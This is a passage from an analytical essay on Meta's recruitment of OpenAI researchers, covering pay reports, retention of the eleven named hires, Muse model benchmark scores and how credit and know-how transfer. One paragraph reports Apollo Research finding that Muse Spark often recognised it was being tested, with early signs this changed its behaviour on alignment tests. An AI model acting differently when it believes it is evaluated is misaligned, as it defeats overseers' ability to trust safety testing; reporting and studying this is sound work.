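A Chinese article about Yu went further, saying in its headline that Zuckerberg had poached a Chinese AI star for 700 million, meaning yuan. The technology outlet Zhidongxi published it on 14 August 2026, the day Yu announced that he was leaving Meta, and it appeared on the news site Phoenix (凤凰网) as *小扎7亿重金挖来，华人AI大牛要离职创业，探索对人类未来至关重要的事* (2026). The headline figure is $100 million converted to yuan and rounded up. The article converts the same sum to 674 million yuan in one place and 690 million in another.

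The article gives no source for Yu's pay. It repeats Altman's claim about signing bonuses, then Bosworth's reply, wrongly credited to Stone, that only a few leaders could expect $100 million in total. It says that Yu, as a key figure in the lab, was "very likely" one of those leaders, but the headline omits "very likely". The article also repeats a social media joke that Real Madrid bought Cristiano Ronaldo from Manchester United for $80 million and Meta bought Yu from OpenAI for $100 million.

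The guess about Yu has some basis, because Yu helped set up the new lab and led its multimodal work. But the same reasoning would support the same $100 million guess about Bi, who had also led a team at OpenAI and was on the same list. It would apply to several of the others too, although Bosworth had said that very few people received such offers.

Zhidongxi's other main theme was nationality and descent. It stressed that seven of the eleven researchers were Chinese, using a word that covers people of Chinese descent regardless of citizenship, and described cracks in Meta's Chinese AI "dream team". The seven are Bi, Chang, Lin, Ren, Sun, Yu and Zhao. The same passage mentions Pang's move to OpenAI, although Pang was never on Zuckerberg's list. For readers in China, the story was partly about the success of people from their own universities, and a huge sum in yuan made that success easy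 to grasp.

### OpenAI's response on pay

Altman's first response, on the podcast, was that a company won't build a good culture if it attracts people with large guaranteed pay up front instead of the work and the mission (Abdullahi, 2025, *Altman Slams Meta Over ‘Crazy’ $100M Poaching Offers to Top OpenAI Researchers*). The argument was convenient for OpenAI, which was trying to keep its staff, but it may still be true.

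After the departures, Mark Chen, OpenAI's chief research officer, wrote to staff that he had "a visceral feeling" about what had happened, according to a WIRED report that Fortune (2025) described on 4 July. He also told them that OpenAI was "recalibrating" pay. Windows Central's *Sam Altman says his CEO ouster "wasn't the craziest thing"* also reported that the company was reviewing its compensation. Together with Bosworth's remark about counter-offers, this suggests that OpenAI considered pay a real reason people might leave. But the review doesn't confirm that Meta had offered anyone $100 million, since offers a tenth of that size could also have prompted it.

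The Decoder wrote that one OpenAI employee told WIRED the reported sums were about what it would take to work at Meta, while others doubted they would have as much influence there. An industry source told The Verge that at least a few hundred leading researchers and engineers were "post-money", meaning they could already afford to retire and would join or stay at a company only if they believed in its vision and leadership. Tulloch's refusal of Meta's first offer fits that description, but he accepted a later one, and his reasons for either decision aren't public.

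## Who stayed, what Meta released and the contest for post-training researchers

Of the eleven researchers on Zuckerberg's list, Jiahui Yu appears to be the only one who had publicly left Meta by December 2026. Yu left in August 2026, after about thirteen and a half months, to start a company. There is much less evidence about the other ten.

### Tracing the eleven

Bi's public profile still lists MSL and gives reinforcement learning, post-training and agents as his areas of work. This is the best available sign of what he does at Meta, and it suggests that he kept his speciality. But people write their own profiles and often don't update them for months after a move. Tech Buzz China's *REN Hongyu (任泓宇)* (2026) listed MSL as Ren's current employer as of 10 June. Zhao became chief scientist in July 2025, and the press would almost certainly have reported a chief scientist's departure.

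No dated public source seems to establish where the remaining seven (Bansal, Chang, Lin, Pobar, Rae, Schalkwyk and Sun) were working in December 2026, so it would be wrong to count them as having stayed. The lack of news is still some evidence that they did, because people follow these careers closely. *Meta hires OpenAI veteran Luke Metz* (Fried, 2026) reports that a poster on X with a good record on such moves had already noticed when Metz, a researcher, joined Meta in August 2026. It is easier to imagine Pobar, who works on inference, leaving unnoticed than Zhao.

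SignalFire, a venture capital firm that tracks technology careers, estimated in 2025 that 64 per cent of staff were still at Meta after two years, against 67 per cent at OpenAI and 80 per cent at Anthropic. If people leave Meta at a steady rate, about a fifth go each year, and about three of the eleven would have left by December 2026. Only one is known to have left, but two unnoticed departures among the seven who have not been traced would bring the total to three.

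Ruoming Pang, Andrew Tulloch and Metz don't belong in this count because Zuckerberg didn't name them in the memo. Pang joined Meta later and then moved to OpenAI, Tulloch left in September 2026, and Metz arrived in August 2026. Including Pang and Tulloch because their exits made headlines would make Meta's retention look worse.

Tulloch's case also shows that a researcher may decide to leave some time before going. Albergotti reported that Tulloch, who had worked in TBD Lab, the memo's new lab, had been delaying his departure until Meta launched its AI assistant, Muse. The day after the launch, he told colleagues he was leaving but didn't say where he was going, according to 凤凰网科技's *曾获扎克伯格15亿美元offer，这位明星AI研究员宣布离开Meta* (2026), a Chinese summary of a Wall Street Journal report. Some researchers still at Meta may have made similar plans.

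Layoffs also affected who stayed. In October 2025 Meta cut about 600 jobs from MSL but spared TBD Lab, which included many of the highly paid recent hires, according to Bloomberg's *Meta Cutting Roughly 600 AI Jobs as Company Aims to Move Faster* (2025).

### Why the counts of early departures disagree

In August 2025, less than two months after the memo, news outlets published different counts of people leaving because they were counting different groups. The Verge counted one, WIRED at least three and Business Insider at least eight.

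The lowest number covers only TBD Lab. *What's really happening with the hires at Meta Superintelligence Labs* (Field, 2025) reports that Meta spokesman Dave Arnold confirmed that one active member, Ethan Knight, had left after less than a month. Arnold said that two others whose exits the press had linked to the lab, Avi Verma and Rishabh Agarwal, had never started roles there.

WIRED's count covered MSL as a whole. The Decoder (2025), summarizing WIRED, wrote that Verma and Knight had each spent less than a month at Meta before returning to OpenAI. That account and Arnold's statement can both be true if Verma joined Meta but never began work in the lab. Arnold's definition was the most favorable to Meta, since someone who signs and then changes their mind is still a recruit the company failed to keep.

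Business Insider's list of departures included researchers, engineers and a senior product leader from across the division. Most were veterans who had helped build Meta's AI infrastructure, according to the financial news site TipRanks. Meta replied that some attrition was normal and that most of these people had worked there for years. That fairly answers the charge that the new hires were fleeing, but losing people who know how the existing systems work can also hurt the company.

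The size of each group also matters. Field described MSL as a division of thousands. If it had 3,000 people, eight exits in two months would be a yearly rate of about 1.6 per cent. That is implausibly low for a technology company, so reporters had probably found only some of the leavers. If TBD Lab had 50 people, its single exit would be a yearly rate of about 12 per cent. A rate based on one person is unreliable, but the group with the fewest exits didn't necessarily have the best retention.

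No one these reports name as leaving was on Zuckerberg's list. Zhao reportedly threatened to return to OpenAI, which was the closest any of the eleven came to leaving early.

### Meta's models and the memo's target

Zuckerberg aimed to reach the frontier "in the next year or so". Meta released Muse Spark, MSL's first model, on 8 April 2026, just over nine months after the memo. It was Meta's first release since Llama 4, according to Artificial Analysis' *Muse Spark* (2026), so Meta had not released the Llama 4.1 and 4.2 models that Zuckerberg had promised staff. It was also the first Meta model that developers could not download.

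Artificial Analysis, a company that benchmarks AI models, gave Muse Spark a score of 52 on its Intelligence Index, which combines several tests. Only Gemini 3.1 Pro, GPT-5.4 and Claude Opus 4.6 ranked higher. Meta acknowledged gaps in coding and in agents that work on long tasks.

Artificial Analysis changes its index, so later scores need some care. By July it had rescored the original Muse Spark at 43 and given the new version 1.1 a score of 51 (Artificial Analysis, *Muse Spark 1.1*, 2026). GPT-5.4, which had been ahead of Meta in April, also scored 51 on the July scale, so Meta had taken three months to match a model that was already available when Muse Spark came out. The score for version 1.2 comes from OODA Loop's *Muse Spark 1.2*, a technology news brief. The score for Muse Wonder Full, the stronger of two models Meta launched on 12 October, comes from Chen's *Meta Muse Wonder Full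 Ties Claude Sonnet 5.5 on AI* (2026).

| Model | Month in 2026 | Index score | Highest score reported for a rival | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Muse Spark 1.1 | July | 51 | Claude Fable 5, 60 | 9 |
| Muse Spark 1.2 | August | 54 | Claude Opus 5, 61 | 7 |
| Muse Wonder Full | October | 56 | Claude Opus 5.5, 58 | 2 |

The October scores also seem to use a new scale, since Claude Opus 5.5 scored lower than its predecessor had in August. The rise from 54 to 56 therefore means little, and the gaps between models are only roughly comparable across the two months. Even so, Meta's best model moved from well behind the leaders to just behind them, and it scored above OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra, which scored 53.

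A single index hides trade-offs such as the one Artificial Analysis (2026) found when it tested version 1.2. The hallucination rate, a measure of how often the model answers wrongly, fell from 38 to 28 per cent. But the model attempted fewer questions and its accuracy slipped from 41 to 38 per cent, so some of the improvement came from declining to answer. An earlier test raised a more serious problem: Apollo Research, which tests models for deceptive behaviour, found that Muse Spark was more likely to recognize that it was being tested than any other model Apollo had observed. Meta followed up and found early signs that this affected the model's behaviour on a few alignment tests, but decided that the problem didn't justify delaying the release.

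Witman reported that Muse Wonder is the first of the lab's models that Meta calls frontier-class. It arrived about fifteen months after the memo, which fits a generous reading of "the next year or so". Zuckerberg used a stronger phrase, "push the frontier", with investors in July 2025. That is harder to defend on this index, where Claude Opus 5.5 still scored higher. Meta reported leading results on some tests of agents, memory and coding, so whether Muse Wonder pushes the frontier depends partly on which abilities count.

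### Why the models can't show what Bi contributed

Meta named no researchers in its announcement of Muse Spark. Its announcement of Muse Wonder credits "teams across Meta" and doesn't appear to mention Bi either. OpenAI's contributor lists at least let readers check whether someone had worked on a model, although they rarely showed how much they had contributed.

Even a credit would leave most of the question open, because much else also changed. Meta trained Muse Wonder at Prometheus, a new data centre drawing about a gigawatt of power. More than 1,000 physicians helped Meta prepare health data for Muse Spark. Mann and Huang's chart of MSL in *Meta Superintelligence Labs*, last updated in January 2026, shows more than 60 leaders and researchers, with nearly 30 reporting directly to Wang.

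In the technical account it published with the Muse Spark announcement, Meta gives pre-training at least as much credit as post-training. Meta says its rebuilt pre-training methods match the capability of Llama 4 Maverick with less than a tenth of the computing power. This is the announcement's clearest comparison with Meta's older work. Zuckerberg mentioned pre-training in only one of the eleven entries in his hiring memo.

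Meta reported that performance during reinforcement learning rose steadily with the logarithm of the number of training steps, so each doubling of steps added a similar amount. The model solved problems more often on a single attempt and more often at least once in sixteen attempts, which suggests that it became more reliable without settling on a single approach to each problem. Accuracy also rose on problems that Meta had kept out of training. One would hope for these results after hiring people like Bansal, Bi and Ren, but Meta published no similar curves from its older methods for comparison.

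The two stages also affect each other. Meta ran Muse Spark 1.3 and Muse Wonder Full at several levels of reasoning effort and plotted their scores on tasks it had targeted in post-training against their scores on tasks it hadn't. At a given score on the targeted tasks, Muse Wonder Full did better on the others. Meta says this is because post-training gains carry over better when the underlying model is larger and stronger. This is plausible, but the two models probably differed in other ways too, so the comparison doesn't isolate the cause.

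If Meta is right, there is no unique way to divide the credit. Suppose, with invented numbers, that an old base model scores 40 with the old post-training and 45 with the new, while a new base model scores 50 with the old post-training and 60 with the new. Of the total gain of 20 points, the new post-training accounts for 5 if it is counted before the new base model and 10 if it is counted after. Outsiders see only the 40 and the 60, and would also have to separate Bi's work from that of everyone else on the post-training teams.

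### Do labs compete for post-training skill in particular?

Six of the eleven hires in the memo had experience in post-training or reasoning. Zeff (2025), in *Meta hires key OpenAI researcher to work on AI reasoning models*, reported that Meta wanted Bansal for that work, and that Bansal had helped start OpenAI's reinforcement learning research with its co-founder Ilya Sutskever. Cheng Lu called the four June departures a "huge loss" to OpenAI, which suggests that these people were hard to replace, though Lu was praising four talented colleagues and did not say that their speciality was scarcer than others.

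Whether six of eleven shows a preference depends on how common such experience was among the people Meta could have hired. If half of them had it, picking eleven at random would produce six or more about half the time; if 30 per cent had it, that would happen about 8 per cent of the time. Nobody has published the share. It was probably high at OpenAI in 2025, after its push into reasoning models, so the list is weak evidence that Meta particularly wanted people with such experience.

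Metz's career shows how hard AI labs can compete for an experienced researcher. He left OpenAI in 2024 for Thinking Machines Lab, returned to OpenAI in early 2026 and joined Meta that August, reporting to Wang. The Next Web covered the move in *Meta hired Luke Metz seven months after OpenAI hired him back*. Fried called Metz a leading researcher but didn't say what he would do at Meta, so the move is weak evidence of demand for any one skill. Barret Zoph, who led post-training at OpenAI until 2024, is a better example of such demand. He followed a similar route through Thinking Machines and back to OpenAI, then went to Google in August 2026.

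Labs have fought just as hard over people outside post-training, and have lost some of them too. In 2024 Google reportedly paid $2.7 billion for a deal that brought back Noam Shazeer, a co-inventor of the transformer, the design used in nearly all language models. In August 2026 Google's chief scientist, Jeff Dean, who is best known for large-scale computing systems, left with three senior colleagues to found a start-up. The Next Web also reported that both co-leads of Gemini quit on the same day, and that OpenAI lost Brad Lightcap, a senior executive, and two sales leaders.

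Meta's plans were also broad. When Wang reorganized MSL in August 2025, he made TBD Lab responsible for "pre-training, reasoning, and post-training." The evidence is consistent with companies competing for people who had already helped build a leading model. Post-training and reasoning were prominent in Meta's mid-2025 hiring mostly because Meta was behind in them.

### How much know-how moves with a researcher

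A researcher who changes jobs can take their judgement, including their memory of what failed, but can't legally take code, training data or a model's weights (the numbers it learns in training). Meta's training of Muse Spark is a good example of such judgement. Meta rewarded the model for correct answers but penalized it for long thinking, because long answers are expensive to provide to billions of people.

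Suppose a correct answer earns one point and each thousand words of thinking loses 0.1. A correct answer after 2,000 words scores 0.8, and a wrong one after 500 words scores −0.05. If the penalty rises to 0.8, the correct answer scores −0.6 and the wrong one −0.4, so training would favour hasty mistakes. The idea is simple, but choosing the penalty takes experiments. Meta also found that the model first improved by thinking longer, then learned to shorten its reasoning, and later lengthened it again as it got better. Someone who had seen a similar pattern elsewhere might know not to stop the run too early.

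California, where OpenAI and Meta both have their headquarters, makes such moves easy by voiding nearly all non-compete clauses, which would otherwise bar people from working for a rival. Trade-secret law still protects information that is valuable because rivals don't know it, provided the owner takes reasonable steps to keep it secret. Copying a file of training settings would be a clear breach, while remembering that high penalties tend to cause trouble is probably general skill. Many cases between these two are uncertain. In *Whyte v. Schlage Lock* (2002), a California appeals court ruled that employers can't block a move merely because the new job would inevitably lead someone to use trade secrets. OpenAI does not appear to have sued any of the seven researchers on Zuckerberg's list who left it for Meta.

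The practical limits may matter more than the legal ones. A post-training researcher depends on software that runs thousands of chips, generates and scores answers, and catches failures, and each lab builds much of its own. The right settings also change with the model and the data. Meta spent nine months rebuilding its pre-training systems before it released Muse Spark, and it also built a new system for reinforcement learning. If the new hires could have reproduced what they had done at OpenAI, the rebuilding would probably have taken less time.

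Meta had no reasoning model when it hired Bi and released one the following April, as we would expect if the recruits brought useful knowledge. But Meta's existing staff could also have learned from the detailed method for training reasoning models that the Chinese company DeepSeek published in January 2025. The hires may have saved Meta months of failed experiments. Testing that would require records of the experiments Meta ran and those the new researchers told it to skip.
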